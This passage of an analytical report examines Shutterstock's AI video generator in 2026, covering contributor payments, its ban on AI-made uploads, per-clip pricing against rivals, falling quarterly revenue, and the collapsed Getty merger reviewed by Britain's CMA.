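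Contributors can opt out of both the unlimited plans and data licensing, but Shutterstock's pages about these choices don't mention a way to stop customers from animating a work. A photographer who objects to a clip may also have trouble suing. Several letters to the CMA point out that Shutterstock's terms require contributors to get the company's written permission before taking legal action against a customer over the use of a work.

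### When a clip starts from text alone

In 2022 Shutterstock promised that when it sold an AI-generated image, everyone whose images had trained the model would get a share of the money. Freethink reported that each person's share would depend on how many of their images were in the training data. According to the 2024 help page on data licensing, the Fund also collects earnings from "downloads of AI-generated content produced with integrated technology on our platform".

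Read literally, that sentence covers a video made with Runway's or Google's model inside Shutterstock. But Shutterstock wrote it about 18 months before launching the video generator and did not repeat the promise in its April or June 2026 announcements. The promise is also about downloads, so contributors probably earn nothing from a clip a customer generates for a storyboard and never downloads.

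The original reasoning is hard to apply to Google. Shutterstock knows whose works it delivered to Runway and can pay those people. If Google trained Veo without Shutterstock's library, no contributor would qualify for a share of the income from a Veo clip. Contributors' income could then depend on which model Shutterstock's Model Match software selected.

Shutterstock could instead pay everyone in the Fund, whichever model made the clip. That would be simpler and probably more generous, but would pay people for a model they may not have helped to train. Shutterstock doesn't appear to have published a rule for this case. The 20% rate applies to data licenses, and the company hasn't disclosed what percentage of the revenue from a generated clip would go to contributors.

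### Why contributors can't submit AI-made clips

Shutterstock sells AI generation to customers but refuses AI-generated work from contributors. It concedes in its content policy that this "may seem contradictory" and gives two reasons. It requires contributors to prove that they own what they submit, and it considers this impossible for AI-generated work because AI models draw on the work of many artists. For most submissions, it also can't verify which model was used, so it can't ensure that the artists whose work trained the model get paid.

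Shutterstock's payment-based reason for refusing AI-made uploads was fairly convincing at first. It said that its partners had trained the models in its image generator on datasets licensed from Shutterstock, so it knew whom to pay. It couldn't tell whom to pay for an upload made with an unknown model. That difference is smaller now that the generator includes Google's models. A customer can make a clip with a Runway model on Shutterstock and license it, but a videographer who makes a similar clip with Runway's model at home can't submit it.

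Shutterstock has a better answer on ownership. Contributors must grant it rights in their work so that it can license the work to others. Customers who generate a clip mainly need permission to use it, and may not care who owns it. But this doesn't explain why Shutterstock could add customers' generated images to its own library, as it did in 2024.

Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated images and video if contributors label them. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* require contributors to hold all the necessary rights and to check that their AI tool's terms allow them to sell the results. For video, Adobe also forbids them to copy another artist's style. Adobe therefore relies on contributors to establish rights that Shutterstock says no individual can prove. Adobe's policy lets people earn money from AI-made clips but exposes other contributors to more competition. In 2023, a vocal group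 of Adobe Stock contributors complained to VentureBeat that AI images were flooding the library and taking their sales.

In *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, Juniper (2026) objects that Getty's iStock is inconsistent in the same way, because it promises that people made every image in its library but encourages customers to change those images with AI. The promise still has some value, because a buyer can start from a real photograph and choose whether to alter it.

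A ban may also help a platform keep its artists. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* examines two Chinese art platforms. Artists became less active on Lofter after it launched an AI image generator, while activity rose on Graffiti Kingdom after it banned AI artwork. The artists worried most about being replaced, poor-quality work and copyright infringement, according to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026). Shutterstock has both a generator and a ban, so the study doesn't predict how its contributors will react.

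### What has happened to contributors' income

The strongest evidence on sales comes from a large stock-image marketplace that began allowing artists to sell AI-generated images in December 2022, except in certain markets. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared how sales changed in the markets that allowed AI images with how they changed in the markets that didn't. The difference between these changes is the effect of allowing AI images if sales in both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

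Goldberg presented updated results in May 2026, summarized in Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026):

| Measure | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| All images produced | +136% |
| Images produced without AI | −15% |
| Active artists not using AI | −29% |
| All sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |

For every 100 sales before the change, the estimates imply 182 after it, of which 110 (about 60%) were of AI images and 72 were of images made without AI. The platform and its buyers did well, while artists who didn't use AI lost more than a quarter of their sales. Some of those artists responded by moving into niches.

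The comparison could be somewhat inaccurate if customers switched between the two groups of images. The study also counts sales, not artists' earnings, and covers images rather than video. Most importantly, artists on that marketplace could sell AI images themselves, while artists at Shutterstock can't, so they may lose sales to generated clips without being able to make up the loss this way.

Contributors describe steeper falls. Sergeeva told the CMA that in several months her Shutterstock income had dropped to a half or even a third of what it was in similar periods of 2023 and 2024, although her portfolio was at least as large. Other contributors reported similar declines in their letters. The writers hoped to persuade the CMA to block the merger with Getty or impose conditions on it, and several make the same arguments in nearly the same order, so the letters aren't fully independent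 accounts.

AI also can't have caused all of the decline. One contributor's minimum royalty fell from $0.38 to as little as $0.10 per download when Shutterstock changed its royalty system in June 2020, more than two years before it launched an image generator. In its earnings FAQ, Shutterstock attributes the 2020 change to an oversupply of content, which had lowered prices and led some platforms to give images away.

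In a 2026 survey by the Association of Photographers, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissions to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. About 600 of the association's 3,000 professional members replied, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to answer.

Brutally Honest Microstock's *Getty and Shutterstock merger falls through* (2026), written by a photographer and videographer, predicts that average earnings will keep falling and advises contributors to specialize instead of uploading more generic material. Footage of real events seems safer, because a news organization can't honestly replace footage of a protest or a football match with a generated clip.

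Shutterstock also offers contributors new kinds of work. *Turn your creativity into income* invites them to make custom material for AI training and to label, review or score content for AI developers. The company says it has paid contributors more than $1 billion since 2003, but this figure doesn't separate AI payments from ordinary royalties. A videographer can't tell from it whether the new work would replace the income lost from stock footage.

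## Does reselling other companies' models pay for Shutterstock?

An advertiser who needs a few seconds of milk pouring into a cup can now generate the shot without Shutterstock. Google and Runway sell access to their models directly, and many platforms resell the same models. Shutterstock can therefore lose the sale of a stock clip to a generated one and earn nothing from the generated clip, because another company sold it.

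Several of these platforms offer more models than Shutterstock has named. Adobe sells Veo 3.1, Gen-4.5, Kling 3.0 and Luma AI's Ray3 in Firefly, alongside its own video model. Magnific, the creative platform formerly called Freepik, lists about 40 video models and modes on its *AI Video Generator* help page, including Veo 3.1 and Gen-4.5. The AI platform ImagineArt resells Veo 3.1, OpenAI's Sora 2 and a Runway model.

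Reselling was still a sensible choice for Shutterstock. Training a leading video model is expensive, and the best model one winter may be out of the top eight by the next. A reseller can replace an old model with a new one. Shutterstock also had little money for anything more ambitious. It spent $17.6 million on product development across all its products in the second quarter of 2026, 15% less than a year earlier. But Adobe and Magnific can switch models just as easily, so the models give Shutterstock no lasting advantage.

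### What Shutterstock adds

Shutterstock's library would be the hardest part of its offer for a new company to build. The company could connect to Veo in weeks, but it would need years to collect tens of millions of photographs and clips with the contributors' permission. A customer who can't describe the café they want may find a photograph of it in the library and animate that.

The library gives Shutterstock much less of an advantage over companies that have their own, such as Adobe, Getty and Storyblocks. Contributors often sell through more than one library. Customers can also license a photograph from Shutterstock and animate it elsewhere, if its license allows that. Shutterstock would then earn the fee for the photograph but nothing from the clip.

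Shutterstock is making its library easier to use outside its own tools. Its ChatGPT app, for example, lets someone drafting a campaign brief preview licensable pictures in the same conversation. Shutterstock described its role as the "licensed content layer" for AI-driven creative work, and noted that OpenAI's users make more than one billion queries a day. The app could bring in customers who would never have visited Shutterstock's website. But ChatGPT can also generate pictures, so licensed pictures have to compete with generated ones in the same window.

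A competitor could easily write a license with similar terms. Matching Shutterstock's willingness to pay claims would be harder, but customers can't judge that willingness without knowing what the company's indemnity for AI video covers. Human review requires trained staff, whom a competitor could also hire. Every clip submitted adds to the cost of review, which limits both how far Shutterstock can expand the service and how easily others can copy it.

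Putting several models on one bill is the easiest part of Shutterstock's offer to copy. Magnific charges for all its models in a single type of credit. Adobe encourages customers to run the same prompt through several models and compare the results, while Shutterstock's Model Match is meant to spare them the choice. Adobe's Firefly is also connected to its video editor, Premiere Pro, so customers can generate and edit a clip without changing suppliers.

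Shutterstock's best advantage may be that many businesses already pay it. A marketing department with an account, a contract and an approved budget may prefer a slightly worse generator to weeks of paperwork with a new supplier. But Adobe has the same advantage, and Shutterstock's shrinks as subscribers leave.

### What one clip costs

Searches turn up no price for using Shutterstock's video generator after the two free generations. Adobe is more generous to people who only want to try the technology, giving free Firefly users a daily allotment of generations for its own video model and some of its partners' models.

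Prices for licensed stock clips are clearer, but the figures come from other websites and don't agree. Dupple, a software review site, puts a Shutterstock video subscription at about $79 a month for five clips, or $15.80 each. A single 4K clip bought without a subscription costs $79 to $179. Coverr, which offers free stock video, gives $59 for five clips, or $11.80 each, and about $159 for 20, or $7.95 each. Coverr has a reason to make Shutterstock look expensive but gives the lower price, so bias probably doesn't explain the difference. Dupple's guide is dated August 2026 but still describes the Getty merger as under review, so its prices may also be old.

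All these figures assume that the customer uses every download. Someone who pays $79 and takes two clips pays $39.50 for each.

Adobe Stock charges $29.99 a month for a plan that allows up to one video. A $59.99 plan allows up to three, or about $20 per video if the customer buys nothing else with it, and includes AI Studio, Adobe's AI tools for editing stock items. Adding AI Studio to the smaller plan costs $10 a month and comes with 4,000 generative credits for "motion edits". Calculating a price per clip from that $10 would require knowing how many credits each edit uses.

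| What the customer buys | Published price | Cost per clip | Length and resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's AI Video Generator | Two free generations, then no price found | Unknown | Not announced |
| Shutterstock stock video, five a month (Dupple) | $79 a month | $79 ÷ 5 = $15.80 | Varies |
| Shutterstock stock video, five a month (Coverr) | $59 a month | $59 ÷ 5 = $11.80 | Varies |
| Shutterstock stock video, single clip (Dupple) | $79 to $179 | $79 to $179 | Varies, 4K |
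| Adobe Stock video, up to three a month | $59.99 a month | $59.99 ÷ 3 = $20.00 | Varies |
| Pond5 VideoAI | 100 credits | No dollar price found | Same price for every length and resolution |
| Adobe Firefly | Free daily allotment, then a paid plan | No dollar price found | Mostly up to 8 seconds, some up to 15; up to 4K |
| Magnific, Veo 3.1 | 800 to 2,400 credits | No dollar price found | 4 to 8 seconds, 720p to 4K |
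| Magnific, Runway Gen-4.5 | 1,100 to 2,200 credits | No dollar price found | 5 to 10 seconds, 720p |
| Veo or Gen-4.5 directly from the provider | No current price found | Unknown | Depends on the model |

Buyers may see dollar prices for these credits at checkout. Adobe's *Get more credits to keep creativity flowing* lists monthly packs for up to 20 or up to 70 five-second videos, so buyers can work out the price per video. At a hypothetical pack price of $20, each video would cost $1 with the smaller pack and 29 cents with the larger.

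Magnific's prices in credits depend heavily on the model. An eight-second clip costs at most 520 credits with Veo 3.1 Lite, 960 with Veo 3.1 Fast and 2,400 with the full Veo 3.1. Magnific charges about the same for Google's and Runway's better models, at 200 to 300 credits per second for the full Veo 3.1 and 220 for Gen-4.5, but Veo 3.1 offers up to 4K and Gen-4.5 only 720p. ImagineArt also charges more for the full Veo 3.1, at 900 credits compared with 350 for the Fast version.

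If these prices roughly follow what the providers charge, Shutterstock has a financial reason to use the cheaper models. With a fixed charge per clip, it would keep more money whenever Model Match picked Veo 3.1 Lite over the full version. A cheaper model isn't always a bad choice, though. In Google's own tests, viewers slightly preferred Lite to Fast for text prompts.

Pond5's flat price gives customers the opposite incentive. Those who don't mind waiting have every reason to choose the longest, sharpest clip from the full Veo 3, and Pond5 has to pay any extra cost.

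A generated clip also takes several attempts, while a customer can watch a stock clip before paying for it. If each attempt costs $2, another invented figure, generation is cheaper than an $11.80 stock clip for up to five attempts and cheaper than a $15.80 clip for up to seven. The editor's time may matter more. At $40 an hour, 30 minutes of an editor's time adds $20 to the cost of a clip, whether the editor spends it rewriting prompts or searching the library.

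### The Unlimited plans

Shutterstock opened two unlimited-download plans worldwide in July. Unlimited Images covers more than 83 million pictures, and Unlimited Plus covers more than 100 million items, including video, music and sound effects. Both plans offer a curated selection rather than the whole library, and a fair-use policy limits downloads.

Shutterstock gave no prices in the announcement. The only figures found come from the software directory Tekpon, which described an earlier single plan that included video. The plan cost $69 a month if paid a year upfront, $99 a month on a 12-month contract and $199 a month without a commitment. It allowed 100 downloads a day and 100 AI image generations a month.

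At $69 a month, a subscriber who downloads five videos pays $13.80 for each, close to the ordinary subscription price, while one who downloads 50 pays $1.38. For a heavy user, licensed footage may be cheaper than generated footage, especially when most generated clips are discarded.

The AI allowance is harder to value. A subscriber who used the old plan only to generate images would pay 69 cents for each one. Shutterstock hasn't published the size of the new allowance. Video models usually cost much more to run than image models, so even 100 credits could cover only a handful of clips.

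The plans could also reduce what Shutterstock earns from some of its better-paying customers. If the prices listed by Tekpon and Dupple still apply, someone who now pays $79 a month for five clips could switch to unlimited downloads for $69. Shutterstock would then earn $10 a month less from that customer while providing more. It would still benefit if the customer would otherwise have cancelled, or if the plans attract enough people who have never paid for stock video.

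### Where a profit could come from

Shutterstock presumably pays the model's provider each time a customer generates a clip, even if the customer discards it. A customer who generates 40 clips and keeps one would therefore cost Shutterstock 40 model runs, whereas the 39 clips a customer views and rejects in the stock library cost it almost nothing.

For example, assume that Shutterstock sells a stock clip and a generated clip for $11.80 each. If its 15% to 40% royalty rates apply to the stock clip, the contributor gets between $1.77 and $4.72, and Shutterstock keeps between $7.08 and $10.03. If each attempt at the generated clip costs Shutterstock $1 and customers keep one clip in eight, the model provider gets $8. That leaves Shutterstock $3.80 for everything else, including whatever it owes contributors. If customers kept one clip in twelve, the provider would get $12 and Shutterstock would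 lose money.

The $1 is an assumption, and the cost of generating video may well fall. Shutterstock can also protect itself by charging for every attempt, as Pond5 does, or by giving subscribers a fixed allowance. But charging for failed attempts gives customers a reason to look for a cheaper platform, and there are plenty.

The generator may be more useful for keeping subscribers. In the second quarter, Shutterstock earned $99.8 million from 951,000 subscribers, or about $105 each, which is $420 a year. If AI generation costs Shutterstock an average of $1 a month for each of its current 890,000 subscribers, the yearly bill would be about $10.7 million. To cover that from revenue, Shutterstock would have to keep about 25,000 subscribers who would otherwise have left. In practice it would need more, because some of that revenue goes to contributors.

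That target may be realistic for a company that lost 61,000 subscribers between June and September. But Shutterstock has not published how many subscribers use the generator, or whether they cancel less often than other subscribers. The company could test the effect on cancellations fairly easily by offering the tool to a random group of customers first and comparing their cancellation rate with that of the rest.

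Selling models may also help Shutterstock's data business. In October 2025, Shutterstock began to offer AI developers custom datasets, professional judgments of which outputs look better, and tests of whether a model is improving (Shutterstock, 2025). A generator on its own website could produce similar information, because each customer who keeps one clip and rejects seven has judged a model's output. Shutterstock hasn't said that it uses customers' choices this way.

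This business has a strategic problem, because Shutterstock helps improve models that compete with its library. In the same announcement, Michelle Kwon, Runway's head of operations and partnerships, said that Shutterstock's expertise and feedback had helped improve Runway's technology overall. Runway can sell the improved model to Shutterstock's customers directly or through Adobe and Magnific. Refusing to help would probably achieve little, though, because Runway could buy data and advice elsewhere and Shutterstock would lose the fee.

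There is no good evidence that the generator makes money for Shutterstock. The company would find it hard to earn much on individual clips because so many others sell the same models. More plausibly, the generator helps modestly by keeping subscribers.

### Shutterstock's results in 2026

Shutterstock reports revenue in two parts. The first, Content, comes mostly from selling licenses to the stock library and probably includes sales of AI-generated clips. The second, Data, Distribution and Services, includes data licensing for AI developers, GIPHY, and the production of custom material.

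| Quarter of 2026 | Content revenue | Data, distribution and services | Total revenue | Paid downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third (July to September) | $158.1 million (−19%) | $15.8 million (−76%) | $173.9 million (−33%) | 90.9 million |
| Second (April to June) | $165.7 million (−17%) | $56.1 million (−16%) | $221.8 million (−17%) | 98.7 million |
| First (January to March) | $178.1 million (about −12%) | $21.0 million (−47%) | $199.2 million (−18%) | 104.1 million |

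The percentages compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025. The third-quarter figures come from secwatch.observer. The others come from the results Shutterstock published in April (Shutterstock, 2026) and August (Shutterstock, 2026). Some of the first-quarter figures are calculated from the half-year totals.

Content revenue fell faster in each quarter. In the third quarter, paid downloads also fell by 19%, so revenue per download was about the same as a year earlier, at roughly $1.74. Revenue seems to have fallen because customers were licensing less, rather than because prices were lower.

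Data revenue fell even more, by about $50 million in the third quarter, which accounts for more than half of the company's lost revenue. These sales are irregular because Shutterstock records the income when it delivers the data, so one large delivery can lift a quarter's results. That happened in the second quarter and possibly throughout 2025. Shutterstock's total revenue grew 6% that year to a record, which Shutterstock (2026) attributed to double-digit growth in data, distribution and services. Nine months later, that division brought in less than a tenth of the company's revenue.

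Shutterstock attributed the decline in content to "weakness in new customer acquisition" and did not say that customers had left for AI. AI is a plausible cause, but Shutterstock also spent 16% less on sales and marketing in the second quarter than a year earlier, and companies that advertise less usually gain fewer new customers.

A change in how Shutterstock handles cancellations may also explain some of the lost subscribers. During the second quarter, it paid $35 million to settle an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, into how it enrolled subscribers and handled cancellations. If Shutterstock has since made it easier to cancel, some of the people who left may have wanted to do so for months.

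The generator went on sale two weeks into the second quarter, and content revenue has fallen faster since then. This doesn't show whether the generator helped, because sales might have fallen even further without it. Shutterstock's second-quarter results did not mention the generator or report any revenue from AI generation. Rik Powell, then interim chief executive, named the company's strengths as its brand, its library, its data and AI services business, GIPHY and its ability to generate cash. He did not include the tools that generate pictures and video for customers.

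The subscriber figures are also a poor test of the new products. Shutterstock counts customers as subscribers only after they have bought a monthly product for at least three months in a row. Anyone who first subscribed for the video generator in April could not appear in the June figure, and anyone who joined for the Unlimited plans, launched in July, could not appear in the September figure. Results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first that could include both groups.

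One figure, average revenue per customer, rose 10% to $292 in the 12 months to June, but this isn't evidence that people are paying extra for AI. Shutterstock divides total revenue by the number of customers, so large data deals and the loss of many small customers both raise the average.

Shutterstock reported a net loss of $197.8 million for the third quarter. Of that, $195.6 million after tax was a write-down, a reduction in the recorded value of businesses it had bought, which used no cash. Without it, Shutterstock would have lost about $2 million. A similar write-down in the second quarter turned what would have been a small profit into a $155.9 million loss.

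Shutterstock's finances are still tight. At the end of June it had $133.2 million in cash and $273.3 million in debt. It then repaid $30 million of borrowing and ended September with $110.5 million in cash. It can't easily sell AI video below cost for several years until others give up, as a richer competitor might.

### The Getty merger and the regulator's view of AI

Getty Images and Shutterstock announced in January 2025 that they would merge. Shutterstock (2026) reported on February 23, 2026, that the US Department of Justice had ended its review without imposing conditions. Britain's CMA took longer, opening its inquiry in August 2025 and beginning an in-depth investigation that November (CMA, *Getty Images / Shutterstock merger inquiry*).

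The CMA looked separately at stock content and at editorial content, which shows real news, sports and celebrities. On May 15, 2026, the CMA concluded that the merger would reduce competition in editorial content for British media but not in stock content anywhere. It allowed the merger on the condition that Shutterstock sell its editorial business, which the two companies had earlier called "peripheral to Shutterstock's core operations".

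The regulator had been worried about stock content too, but it changed its mind largely because of generative AI, which kept improving during the investigation. After collecting more evidence, including a customer survey, it decided that large AI companies with no photographs or footage of their own would probably compete increasingly with Getty and Shutterstock. It also expected stronger competition from Adobe and the design platform Canva, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026).

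The CMA was asking whether the combined company could raise its prices or offer customers less. If customers can turn to AI when stock licenses get expensive, the combined company can't raise prices by much, which helps the case for the merger. But Shutterstock can't raise its prices by much on its own either, which is bad for its business.

The finding is a forecast about competition, and the CMA did not conclude that generated clips had already replaced stock video. It also covered photographs, illustrations and video together, and AI may be taking sales from some of these faster than from others. Evidence that AI was a serious competitor helped Getty and Shutterstock, since it made their merger look less harmful. But the CMA had doubted them at first and had its own survey evidence, so it didn't simply accept their word.

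AI competes least with editorial content, which has to show real events. The regulator found that Shutterstock was one of the few real alternatives to Getty for British media, so the merger would have required Shutterstock to give up its editorial business.

Getty ended the agreement in early July 2026. Margot Daly, who chaired the inquiry, called this "ultimately a commercial choice". The CMA added that the sale of the editorial business was at an advanced stage, with several potential buyers. The companies had promised that merging would save $150 million to $200 million a year, mostly in stock content, and the CMA said the sale would not have reduced those savings. The regulator has an interest in showing that it didn't cause the deal to fail, but it had approved the merger on terms the companies had once offered themselves. Shutterstock's falling sales may have made the merger less attractive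 to Getty, although the CMA did not give that as a reason.

### Since the merger collapsed

On July 14, Paul Hennessy stepped down as chief executive, effective immediately, and Powell, the finance chief, took over temporarily. Shutterstock's shares closed at $7.61, according to StockStory's *Why Shutterstock (SSTK) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026). At that price the company was worth about $280 million, not much more than its debt.

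Nine days later, Shutterstock suspended its dividend to pay down debt, and its chief accounting officer resigned. The shares fell another 24.9% that afternoon, according to StockStory's *Why Shutterstock (SSTK) Shares Are Plunging Today* (2026). Shutterstock announced the worldwide launch of its Unlimited plans the same day. The dividend had cost $13.2 million in the second quarter, so suspending it saves about $53 million a year.

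Since then, Shutterstock has mostly cut costs. In August, Powell said earlier measures were saving more than $70 million a year and that he wanted another $60 million by the end of 2026. By the third quarter, operating expenses were 30% lower than a year earlier, and the company was on course for the extra savings. Together, the two programs would save about $130 million a year, close to the savings promised from the merger, but Shutterstock has to make these cuts alone while its sales fall.

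Cost cuts make reselling more attractive to Shutterstock, because other companies pay to develop the models. The cuts also make it harder to build things that competitors lack, such as a good video editor or a large review team.

Oringer returned as chief executive on October 28, Shutterstock's second change of chief executive in less than four months. Assi, who now runs daily operations, came from Envato, a digital-asset company that Shutterstock bought in 2024. Powell gave up the finance chief job on November 2, and Scott Grossman replaced him on an interim basis.

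In August, Powell said he looked forward to discussing the company's long-term strategy "in the coming weeks". At the end of October, Shutterstock was still reviewing that strategy and canceled another call with investors, according to AiSeek's *Shutterstock appoints founder Jon Oringer CEO and Hichame Assi president and COO* (2026). The company has not yet said publicly how much it plans to spend on AI video or how it expects to make money from it.
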